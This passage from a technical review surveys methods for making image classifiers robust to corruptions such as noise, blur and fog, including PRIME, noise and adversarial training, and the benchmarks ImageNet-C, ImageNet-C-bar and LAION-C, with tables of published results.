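Within each family, the designer sets limits on the strength and smoothness of the changes. PRIME then draws functions from the maximum-entropy distribution within those limits, which makes as few further assumptions as possible about which changes are likely. It applies short random chains of these functions to an image and averages the results with random weights, much as AugMix does.

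PRIME has the lowest mCE of the augmentation methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, at 57.5, against 64.9 for AugMix combined with Stylized-ImageNet and 72.7 for AutoAugment. All three figures are for ResNet-50 and come from the original papers. Those papers did not all follow the same procedure, so small differences in the comparison mean little, but PRIME's lead over AutoAugment is too large to dismiss for that reason.

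The three families are broad, but none of them simulates a water drop on the lens or the loss of part of an image in transmission. Anyone who needs those corruptions has to add functions for them.

### Noise training

Early attempts to train with Gaussian noise gave disappointing results on other corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results by tuning the noise's standard deviation, σ. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and the other half had Gaussian noise added to every pixel. The best σ was about 0.5, higher than the 0.38 that ImageNet-C uses at severity 5.

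Their comparison shows accuracy in per cent on clean ImageNet, on ImageNet-C and on its 12 types other than noise:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet | 74.6 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
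| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial noise in 3 × 3 patterns | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| The same, with Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Training with Gaussian noise gives higher accuracy than AugMix on the full benchmark, but AugMix is ahead once the noise types are removed. The averages imply that noise training raised accuracy on the three noise types from about 27% to 59%, which accounts for more than half of its total gain. Accuracy on the other 12 types rose by nearly five points, which is still impressive for a method that takes a few lines of code.

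Training with noise works better when half of each batch is left clean. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and noise with σ at 0.05 nearly always has a total length close to 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77. If every training image is noisy, the model trains on images at about this distance from the originals and almost none closer. Kireev and colleagues found that such a model did best at nearly the noise strength used in training and worse with more or less noise. Its accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for a model whose batches were half clean. On ImageNet-100, adding noise to every image gave 46.7%, slightly below ordinary training, and adding it to half gave 55.2%. Keeping half the images clean did not fully solve the problem, because the loss on ImageNet-100 still peaked at σ of about 0.2, between the clean images and the noise used in training.

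Patch Gaussian (Lopes and colleagues, 2019) adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. The model can use fine detail in the rest of the image but must also work without it inside the square. In the comparison above, Patch Gaussian did worse than tuned noise applied to the whole image.

Adversarial noise training replaces the fixed bell curve with noise that a second network, the generator, learns to make as harmful as possible. The objective is

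$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

with clipping of the pixel values and a fixed total size for δ. Unlike the attacker in Mądry et al.'s formula, the generator can't design a change for each picture. It chooses only the distribution *p*_φ from which the noise comes, and it treats each pixel separately. The program alternates between updating the generator to increase the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to reduce it.

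The classifier could forget earlier kinds of noise as the generator moves to new ones. Rusak and colleagues therefore save old versions of the generator. Half of each batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator and 20% has noise from older versions. Without the older versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C drops from 51.1% to 48.9%. They also regularly start a new generator from scratch, in case the old one is stuck on a pattern that the classifier already handles.

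Another version lets neighbouring pixels influence each other within 3 × 3 squares, which produces small flecks. It does better on snow, which the flecks resemble. But outside the noise types, neither version beats plain Gaussian noise by more than 0.6 points, and on MNIST-C plain and adversarial noise gave similar results. Tuned Gaussian noise is therefore a sensible first experiment, and the generator is worth using only if it improves results enough to justify its extra complexity.

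### Why noise training can hurt in fog

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses image frequencies to explain why training with noise makes models more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, with low frequencies forming its broad light and dark areas and high frequencies forming its fine detail. Yin and colleagues subtracted clean images from corrupted ones and measured the frequencies in the difference. They also added wave patterns to test images, one frequency at a time, and recorded how often each model failed.

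Noise training and adversarial training both made models more robust to corruptions concentrated in high frequencies but less robust to those concentrated in low frequencies, such as fog and reduced contrast.

An example with invented numbers shows one way that training with Gaussian noise could make a model less robust to low contrast and fog. Suppose the broad pattern of a boat against the sea has a strength of 0.20, and the fine pattern of its rigging has a strength of 0.02. Gaussian noise has about the same strength at every frequency, say 0.05. During training, the noise hides the rigging but not the broad pattern, so the model learns to rely on the broad pattern and ignore anything weaker than 0.05. If the contrast then drops to a fifth, the strength of the broad pattern falls to 0.04, and the model may ignore it too. Fog lowers the contrast in a similar way and adds cloud patterns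 at the low frequencies the model now depends on.

Kireev and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10, where noise training, adversarial training and a related method all reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. Noise training also lowered average accuracy on weather and digital corruptions. The ImageNet results are consistent with this, because an average over 12 types can rise even if one or two of them get worse. Anyone who uses noise to train a model for a road or harbour camera should check its accuracy on fog separately.

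Yin and colleagues suggest using more varied augmentations to avoid the trade-off. Some later methods work on frequencies directly. AFA (Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a randomly chosen wave pattern to each colour channel, so training can cover low frequencies as well as high ones. Its reported mCE of 68 is much worse than PRIME's, so wide frequency coverage alone does not seem to be enough.

### Small worst-case changes

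Adversarial training changes each image in the way that most increases the model's loss. For a small limit ε, one step is enough:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. With ε set to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, a pixel value of 120 becomes 119 or 121. The model then trains on the altered image.

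Adversarial training can help against ordinary corruptions if the perturbation limit ε is tuned for them, though for years most researchers thought it did not. Rusak and colleagues tested a published ResNet-50 with adversarial training and found 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, against 39.2% for an ordinary one, with especially large losses on fog and contrast. But the developers of the adversarially trained model had chosen ε to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues tuned ε for corruptions instead, using CIFAR-10. The usual ε of 8/255 gave 73.8% accuracy on corrupted images, about the same as ordinary training at 74.5%, whereas 1/255 gave 82.7%. A larger ε reduces clean accuracy too much, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it.

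Limiting the total size of the change (ℓ2) instead of the change to each pixel gave 83.4%. The best limit was 0.1, though most common corruptions change an image by roughly ten times that or more. Kireev and colleagues suggest that pushing the model's decision boundary away from the nearest harmful change also pushes it away in other directions. That is plausible, but they have not proved it for corruptions as varied as these.

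The gain also depends on the dataset. On ImageNet-100, adversarial training improved accuracy on corrupted images by less than one percentage point, from 47.5% to 48.4%. A developer who works with full-size photographs shouldn't expect the nine points seen on CIFAR-10.

The same paper introduces RLAT, which makes small adversarial changes to the features inside the network as well as to the pixels. It works best combined with other methods. On ImageNet-100, adding it to AugMix with the consistency loss raised accuracy on corrupted images from 59.3% to 61.1% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.4% to 87.1%. Kireev and colleagues chose the main settings by accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which normally makes results look too good, but they checked that choosing them on the four validation corruptions led to the same results.

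### Which operations overlap with the benchmark

Researchers follow Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions by removing overlapping operations from their augmentations, but they disagree about how similar the remaining operations may be to those corruptions.

For AugMix, Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues took AutoAugment's operations and removed contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout, which blanks out a square, but kept posterising. Rusak and colleagues point out that a posterised picture looks rather like a heavily compressed JPEG, because both turn smooth areas into flat patches. Posterising and JPEG compression work in completely different ways, so a rule based on comparing code would allow posterising, while one based on comparing pictures might not.

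Rusak and colleagues put their results in brackets when training included a corruption from the test. They bracketed plain Gaussian noise and pixel-by-pixel adversarial noise, but not the 3 × 3 version, because they considered its flecks different enough from the test corruptions. Kireev and colleagues disagree and count the 3 × 3 version as a partial overlap too, because part of the generator's random Gaussian input passes through to its output. They also argue that removing only Gaussian noise from the test would not make the comparison fair, because training on it also helps with the other noise types.

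Kireev and colleagues use only random cropping and mirroring unless they are testing a named augmentation. Other recent papers are less strict. Siedel and colleagues evaluate TrivialAugment on the full set of 19 standard corruptions, even though it includes brightness and contrast, which are among them. PRIME is harder to judge because its random filters and colour curves contain no function called "blur" or "contrast", but some random draws will have nearly the same effect.

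A sensible report therefore lists every training operation, names the test corruptions that resemble it, and gives the average with and without those corruptions. Some of these gains shrink on tests that use unfamiliar corruptions, which the next section covers.

The rule exists so that the test measures how well a method handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. It should not stop anyone from making a product safer. If a camera will be used in fog, its developer should train the model on fog and choose other corruptions for the held-out test.

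### Costs in clean accuracy and computation

In the table for ResNet-50, AugMix raises clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, Gaussian noise lowers it by 0.2 and Stylized-ImageNet lowers it by 1.5. These changes depend on the training procedure. Kireev and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet-100 with noise in half of each batch, using the noise strength that worked best on corrupted images. This lowered clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Rusak and colleagues started from a trained classifier, which probably explains some of the difference.

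A one-point loss in clean accuracy matters more for systems that rarely see corrupted images. If 99% of a camera's pictures are clean, its model gains little from robustness training that makes it worse on them. Suppose training cuts clean accuracy from 90% to 89% and raises accuracy on corrupted images from 50% to 60% (invented figures). Overall accuracy then improves only if more than one image in 11 is corrupted. The training may still be worthwhile below that rate if errors on corrupted images are more dangerous.

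Training time varies widely. Simple noise costs almost nothing. AugMix with its consistency loss has to process three versions of every image, so training takes up to three times as much computation. On one graphics processor, Kireev and colleagues measured these times:

| Training of ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 (hours) | ImageNet-100 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial, one step | 1.3 | 5.8 |
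| RLAT | 1.8 | 6.2 |

Fast PAT, an earlier method that searches for harmful changes in ten steps, took 9.4 hours on CIFAR-10 and was less accurate on corrupted images than RLAT. None of these methods slows down the finished model.

### Recent methods

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) changes the network's first layer instead of relying on altered training images. That layer consists of filters, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as an edge. The researchers observed that features inside a network become less stable under corruption from layer to layer, so they try to improve stability at the start:

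1. After each of the first few rounds of training, the program shows the network a batch of clean images and corrupted copies.
2. It measures how similar the filters' responses to the two are, and keeps the best set of filters found so far.
3. It then discards the less stable half of this set.
4. It fills the gaps with flipped or rotated-looking copies of the stable filters, whose input channels it also shuffles.
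5. It freezes the layer, and the rest of the network trains as usual.

The method adds about a third of a second to a 38-minute training round. It lowers ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 72.4 and its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. It also improves robustness when combined with existing augmentations. Adding it to AugMix lowers the mCE from 72.8 to 68.1 and clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

To choose the filters, the program corrupts images with contrast changes and noise, which are also in ImageNet-C. The model does not train on these images, but they influence which filters the program keeps. The paper tried other alterations on ResNet-18. Contrast and noise raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.9%, and solarising, which inverts bright pixels, raised it to 33.8%. Repeated runs of the standard method ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so the difference between the two alterations could be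 chance. The gain over the baseline seems well supported, since every run was more accurate than the baseline.

The results for single corruptions partly fit the frequency analysis. For a ResNet-50 with modern training, the method cut the corruption error for Gaussian noise from 67.5 to 57.0 but raised it for fog from 48.8 to 52.5. On ConvNeXt-Base, a larger network, it lowered both errors.

Siedel and colleagues studied a different problem. A strong augmentation can hide the object, and training then teaches the model to be certain about a picture that no longer supports the label. Adaptive label smoothing lowers the confidence of the label as the alteration gets stronger. In one version, the label loses

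$$\alpha=\phi^{2}(1-p_{\min})$$

of its confidence, where φ is the strength from 0 to 1 and *p*_min is the lowest confidence allowed. With φ at 0.5 and *p*_min at 0.7, the target for "car" drops from 100% to 92.5%.

This helped when training used a single kind of alteration, such as blanking out part of the picture. With TrivialAugment's full set of operations, no improvement was larger than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, smoothing so much that the confidence could fall as low as random guessing reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 31.0% to 26.4%. Even with softer labels, the alterations should therefore stay within a range where the object is visible.

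### Do larger models still need augmentation?

Larger networks tend to be more robust. Wang and colleagues compared 35 networks and found that the mCE fell steadily as size grew to about 100 million parameters, then hardly at all. There were exceptions even below that size. ResNet-152 had an mCE of 57.0, slightly worse than the 56.7 of the smaller ResNet-101, though both did better than the still smaller ResNet-50, which had an mCE of 68.0.

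More training data did not always help either. A medium-sized vision transformer (ViT-B) did best after pre-training on the largest collection, which included two billion web images, but a larger one (ViT-L) did best with a collection based on 400 million. How a model is trained can also matter as much as its size. Wang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 variant taught by a larger model beat bigger models from the same family that had been fine-tuned after pre-training on a large dataset.

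*Suppress and Diversify* shows the effect of the training procedure more directly. A modern recipe with TrivialAugment, image mixing and 600 rounds of training instead of 90 lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 66.5. The same recipe hardly changed the mCE of the much smaller MobileNetV2, which went from 86.2 to 86.1. A small network may lack the capacity to benefit from this much variety, so developers building for phones or cheap cameras should not assume that a recipe for larger networks will work.

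The paper's own method still improved the mCE of ConvNeXt-Base, the most accurate network it tested on ImageNet, by 2.9 points. In SpaceDG, the 2026 test of spatial reasoning, a multimodal model also improved after training on degraded pictures. Both results suggest that such training can still help larger models, but they do not settle whether it helps the largest models of 2026, since *Suppress and Diversify* calls its models moderate in scale and leaves larger ones to future work. *LAION-C* showed that web-scale training data already contains many ordinary corruptions, so extra blur or JPEG compression may help a model trained on such data less than it helps one trained only on ImageNet.

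### Matching the training to the operating conditions

When the developer knows which corruptions to expect, as with a camera above a conveyor belt, they can write functions that simulate the dust, ageing lamps and sensor faults on the list, and train on the resulting images. The strengths should cover the whole range in the requirement, and corruptions that occur together should be combined in the order in which they physically occur. Part of each batch should stay clean, for the reason shown by the noise experiments. AugMix with its consistency loss is a reasonable addition if it does not reduce accuracy on clean images. The developer should leave out rotations if the model must detect tilted labels, and colour changes if it must detect discoloured parts.

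**Partly known conditions.** The harbour camera will meet fog, darkness, spray, compression and effects that nobody has thought of. The developer can combine functions that simulate the known corruptions with a broad method such as AugMix or PRIME. Noise is worth adding for the night images if it doesn't worsen the fog result. To check whether the broad method helps with unlisted corruptions, the developer can leave one or two listed types, such as spray, out of a trial training run and test on them. The final model can then train on spray as well, but its spray result will no longer measure robustness to unseen corruptions. If the port has pairs of clear and degraded photographs, a model can also learn the alterations from them, as a later section explains.

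**Unknown conditions.** The developer of an app that accepts photographs from anyone can't usefully list the limits of the corruptions it will meet. They should start with a model that has already seen varied web images, measure it on several kinds of corruption, and only then add training. AugMix with the consistency loss has the best record among the simpler methods, since it also improved clean accuracy in both comparisons on ImageNet data. PRIME is the natural alternative when the operations in AugMix seem too narrow. Combining methods based on different assumptions about the corruptions often helps, as it did for adversarial noise with Stylized-ImageNet and for AugMix with RLAT, but the gains do not simply add up. The developer should therefore test the model with and without each addition, on corruptions that were not used to choose the settings.

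## Testing on corruptions that training did not cover

Training on one corruption sometimes makes a model more robust to another, but it's hard to predict from how the pictures look whether it will. In early experiments on blur and noise, it helped in some cases and not in others.

### Early results on blur and noise

Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, took VGG-16, a standard classifier of the time, and trained it for three more rounds on various mixtures of sharp and blurred ImageNet pictures. The training blurs were defocus and camera shake, which spreads each point of the picture along a random curve. The tests also included horizontal motion blur. The table shows how often the right label was among the network's top five, in per cent:

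| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused | Trained on sharp and shaken | Trained only on strongly defocused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 16.1 |
| Strong defocus | 61.0 | 87.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
| Camera shake | 69.0 | 80.8 | 88.8 | 60.5 |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 28.0 |

Training on camera shake helped with all three kinds of blur. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but slightly reduced accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues think this is because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, whereas horizontal motion removes it in only one. The network trained only on strongly defocused pictures could hardly recognise sharp ones.

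Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, grouped ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, car and chair, and trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which adds a random value from a fixed range to every pixel. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

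Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on those eight, but classified only 11 to 14% of images correctly with the missing noise. Random guessing would get 6.25%, and a network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

However, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) later found, in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, that training on one of ImageNet-C's three noise types helps a lot with the other two. They kept half of each training batch clean, which tends to improve the performance of networks trained on noise. Geirhos and colleagues converted their images to greyscale and cut the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, so their networks faced more than a change in noise type. These differences may explain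 the conflicting results, but neither study tested this.

### Measuring similarity between augmentations and corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a way to predict when training on one change to an image will help with another. In a small first experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained each network with a single type of operation, overlaying several randomly altered copies of each picture, and then tested it on motion blur. Shifting, shearing and rotating reduced the errors considerably, while operations on colour and brightness made no difference. None of the networks had trained on blur, but overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

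Removing every blur function from training therefore doesn't exclude images that look blurred. To handle such cases, Mintun and colleagues needed a measure that compares the effects of two transformations instead of their code.

They used a classifier that had trained without any of the augmentations in question, and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, which summarise a picture just before the network chooses a label. A transformation *t* is then represented by the average change it causes in these values:

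$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here *f̂*(*x*) is the list of values for image *x*, and *D_S* is a random sample of images. Two transformations are similar if their lists *f*(*t*) are close.

An augmentation method produces many different transformations, so there is more than one way to measure its distance from a corruption. The simplest is to compare the averages:

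$$d_{\text{avg}}=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p_a}[f(a)]-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

where *p_a* is the distribution of augmentations and *p_c* that of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues propose the minimal sample distance instead, which uses only the augmentation that comes closest to the average corruption:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\,f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\,\big\|$$

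*A* is a large random sample of what the augmentation method produces.

Suppose the feature space has only two dimensions, with impulse noise at (4, 0) and motion blur at (0, 4), and suppose an augmentation method produces impulse noise 5% of the time and motion blur the other 95%. The method's average is (0.2, 3.8), which is 5.4 away from impulse noise. Its minimal sample distance is 0, because some of its samples are impulse noise.

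The smaller figure predicts the error better. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. They attribute this to networks being good at memorising rare examples, so that a few similar training images are enough. A broad augmentation method is far from each corruption on average but may still produce some images that resemble it.

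### Testing the measure on 512 augmentation schemes

To test whether the distance predicts errors in general, the team built augmentation schemes from the nine basic operations of AugMix, five of which change geometry and four colour. Including or leaving out each operation gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and measured its errors on the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. They calculated each minimal sample distance by searching 100,000 random augmentations for the closest one.

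They then compared distance and error with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the schemes rank in the same order on both measures and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were brightness (0.27), JPEG compression (0.33) and pixelation (0.35). The pattern was much the same with features from a different network.

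Because its value for JPEG is low, the measure cannot settle the dispute over AugMix's posterising, which Rusak and colleagues think looks too much like JPEG compression. The measure is more useful for noise and most kinds of blur. It places Patch Gaussian close to the noise types, as expected, but also close to frosted glass blur, which shuffles neighbouring pixels and so leaves something like noise.

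The correlation might have other causes, so Mintun, Kirillov and Xie also changed the distance directly, in an experiment described in their *Supplemental Material*. They drew 100,000 random AugMix alterations, sorted them by distance to the test corruptions and trained networks on only part of the list. Training on about 100 of the nearest alterations was enough to beat ordinary AugMix, though only by around one percentage point. Training on the farthest ones reduced accuracy by about five points. These results are better evidence that similarity itself matters than the correlation is.

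The experiment also supports broad augmentation. Showing the network similar alterations constantly rather than occasionally gained only that one point, so a developer can add operations that resemble other corruptions without losing much on the first ones.

### ImageNet-C-bar

If similarity explains the success of an augmentation method on ImageNet-C, the method should do worse on corruptions that are unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this. They selected its corruptions as follows:

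1. They wrote 30 new corruption functions based on image filters and noise patterns available online, each with ten strengths at which people could still recognise the picture.
2. They put together 100,000 possible benchmarks, each with ten of these corruption types at five strengths. In each one, the average error of an ordinarily trained network had to be within 1% of its error on ImageNet-C.
3. For every corruption in a possible benchmark, they measured the distance to the nearest corruption in ImageNet-C. They compared averages here, because a single corruption is much narrower than an augmentation method.
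4. They ranked the 30 types by how much each one added to a benchmark's distance from ImageNet-C, repeated the procedure five times and kept the top ten.

The condition on the error in the second step matters because stronger damage usually moves a picture further in the feature space. A search for distance alone would probably have picked the most damaging corruptions, and a robust model's higher error could then mean only that the new test was harder. The team also settled on the procedure before looking at the results for any augmentation method.

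The ten types include cloudy noise patterns, concentric waves, sparkles and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. These are the average errors of ResNet-50 in per cent:

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial noise in 3 × 3 patterns | 48.8 | 53.9 |
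| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform almost equally on ImageNet-C, beating ordinary training by 8.9 and 8.8 points, so those results alone give no reason to prefer AugMix. On ImageNet-C-bar, AugMix's advantage over ordinary training falls to 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian's falls to 1.1. The last three networks in the table are less comparable with the rest because they were already trained when obtained, with different training settings.

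The larger increases in the table probably come from the augmentations rather than from ImageNet-C-bar being harder than ImageNet-C for any good network. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of the two benchmarks only for an ordinary network, but they also tested five networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design or training data. Three of them had lower error rates on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, and the other two had error rates at most 1.1 points higher.

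### How much of the improvement carries over

The averages on ImageNet-C-bar depend heavily on a few corruption types. Every augmentation method in the table does better than ordinary training on "blue noise sample", which scatters dark pixels over the picture and resembles impulse noise. AutoAugment also does well on the checkerboard, perhaps because its shifts and rotations leave empty areas in the training pictures. Without these two types, the average error is 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, so the two augmentation methods lose almost all of their advantage. AugMix is still about three points better than ordinary training, at 54.3%.

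Mintun and colleagues chose the two types to illustrate a point, and the stronger methods keep much more of their advantage when those types are left out. Averaging the published errors for the other eight types gives 49.8% for DeepAugment with AugMix, so 7.6 points of its 9.4-point advantage remain. But this advantage is also uneven, as the combination lowers the error by 31 points on single-frequency noise and by little more than two on inverse sparkles.

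More recent results are also mixed. *Suppress and Diversify* gives the mCE on both benchmarks:

| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C mCE | ImageNet-C-bar mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 |

Improvements often shrink outside ImageNet-C, but not always. TrivialAugment is the best of the three single augmentations on ImageNet-C and the worst on ImageNet-C-bar. But Mixup, which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels, gains five points on ImageNet-C and eight on ImageNet-C-bar. The modern recipe described in the previous section also gains more on ImageNet-C-bar.

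*Suppress and Diversify* introduces a method that, when added to AugMix, improved the result on ImageNet-C but slightly raised the mCE on ImageNet-C-bar, from 74.8 to 75.4. For VGG-19, an older network, the method lowered the mCE on both benchmarks, with the larger improvement on ImageNet-C-bar.

### Splitting corruption types into development and test sets

Mintun and colleagues compare augmentations to a training set and corruption types to a test set, but both are tiny. ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types, and several augmentation methods combine only about ten basic operations. With so little data, researchers would normally develop a method on one part and keep another for the final test. Mintun and colleagues propose that researchers do the same with corruption types, tuning their methods on one group and reporting results on a second, dissimilar group.

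ImageNet-C comes with four extra corruption types for development, but Mintun and colleagues consider them too similar to the main 15. For example, speckle noise grows in proportion to brightness, while shot noise, one of the main 15, grows with the square root of brightness. Both cover the picture with fine grain that is stronger in bright areas, so a model that has learned to ignore one will probably ignore the other.

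Researchers still use these types as held-out corruptions. In *BIRD*, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025) train a "student" network to organise pictures internally in the same way as a robust "teacher" network. The teachers trained on all 15 types in ImageNet-C, while the students trained only on clean pictures, and the final test used the four extra types. With a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a small student's average accuracy over clean and corrupted pictures rose from 51.3% to 54.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

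The test is fair to the other transfer methods in the study because it used the same four corruption types for all of them. It also shows that a student can become robust without seeing corrupted images. But the teachers had already trained on shot noise and defocus blur, so good results on speckle noise and Gaussian blur are weak evidence of robustness to corruptions that are new to both teacher and student. Testing on lens obstructions or the patterns in ImageNet-C-bar would have been more informative.

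To find near-duplicates, a tester can use the overlap score that Laugros and colleagues developed. It requires three copies of a network. Copy 0 trains on clean pictures, copy 1 also trains on corruption *c*₁, and copy 2 also trains on corruption *c*₂. Let *R* be a copy's accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by its accuracy on clean ones. The overlap is

$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{1}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}{R^{2}_{c_2}-R^{0}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{2}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}{R^{1}_{c_1}-R^{0}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}$$

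where the raised number is the copy and the lowered one is the corruption in the test. Each fraction compares the benefit of training on the other corruption with the benefit of training on the tested one. Suppose training on blur raises *R* for blurred pictures from 0.40 to 0.80, and training on noise raises it to 0.50. The first fraction is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. If the fraction in the other direction is 0.35, the overlap is 0.30 (invented figures). A score of 1 means that training on either corruption is as good as training on the other, and 0 means that there is no benefit on average.

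Laugros and colleagues calculated the score for every pair of corruption types in ImageNet-C. This required training thirty networks and took two weeks on one graphics processor. The noise types overlapped strongly with one another. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped considerably.

They also found two simple corruptions that did not overlap with any of the 15. One covers the edges of the picture with a plain frame and the other covers a random square. Of the four robust models they tested, DeepAugment had the lowest errors on ImageNet-C but the highest on both new corruptions. Its corruption error was 60 for the frame and 72 for the square, compared with 53 and 63 for an ordinary ResNet-50. This gap matters outside the laboratory because a patch of dirt on a lens could have much the same effect as the square.

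A sensible split therefore keeps similar corruptions together. If shot noise is in the development set, speckle noise should be there too, and the test set should contain a corruption that overlaps little with either, such as obstructions. Teams that can't train a network for every corruption can use Mintun and colleagues' distances, which need only one trained network, or at least group the corruptions by how they change the image.

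The test set also loses its value if researchers keep choosing methods by their results on it. ImageNet-C-bar has been public since 2021, so new methods can be tuned to it just as earlier ones were tuned to ImageNet-C. *Uniformity First* (2025), which adapts a model to corrupted images while it is in use, avoids tuning to ImageNet-C-bar by choosing its settings on four corruption types from ImageNet-C, and then tests on both benchmarks. But the model it adapts is a version of CLIP already trained on about two billion web images, and nobody controlled which corruptions those images contained.

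### Models that have already seen the corruptions

Any model trained on web images may score well on ImageNet-C only because it has seen similar damage before. This matters to someone who takes the score as evidence that the model will also handle corruptions nobody has listed, but not much to someone who just wants the model to work in fog, however it learned to.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C for this second purpose. They looked for distortions that would be very rare even in web-scale datasets and that test abilities needed for recognising objects, such as piecing together a shape from fragments. They chose six distortions from a larger pool and gave each five levels. They tuned the levels so that accuracy falls gradually and, at the highest level, either people or a medium-sized vision transformer can only guess.

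The dataset uses 16 broad classes with 273 ImageNet pictures each, which gives just over 131,000 distorted images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it, and 19 people judged 600 images each. The models included large ones trained on web images and older ones trained only on ImageNet.

The team's search of LAION had already found pictures like those in ImageNet-C. The team also measured each benchmark's distance from LAION using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and spread of a network's features over two sets of pictures. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also did much worse on LAION-C, which the team takes as further evidence that the benchmark's distortions are unfamiliar.

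The FID result is useful, but FID compares whole datasets, so the result also reflects differences in what the photographs show. The lower accuracy is weaker evidence. Mintun and colleagues matched the difficulty of their two benchmarks for an ordinary network, whereas Li and colleagues made LAION-C hard on purpose. Even at the lowest level, the stickers hide about 66% of the object. A model may fail on such a picture because too little of the object is visible, whether or not its training included similar pictures.

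To check that the pictures still contain enough information, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after, next to that of the best human observer, in per cent:

| Distortion | What it does | Before | After | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a different picture of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 | 58.0 |
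| Vertical lines | redraws the picture in short, bent lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the picture and its colours sideways | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | covers the picture with coloured shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | covers the picture with small pieces of others | 24.6 | 67.4 | 35.7 |

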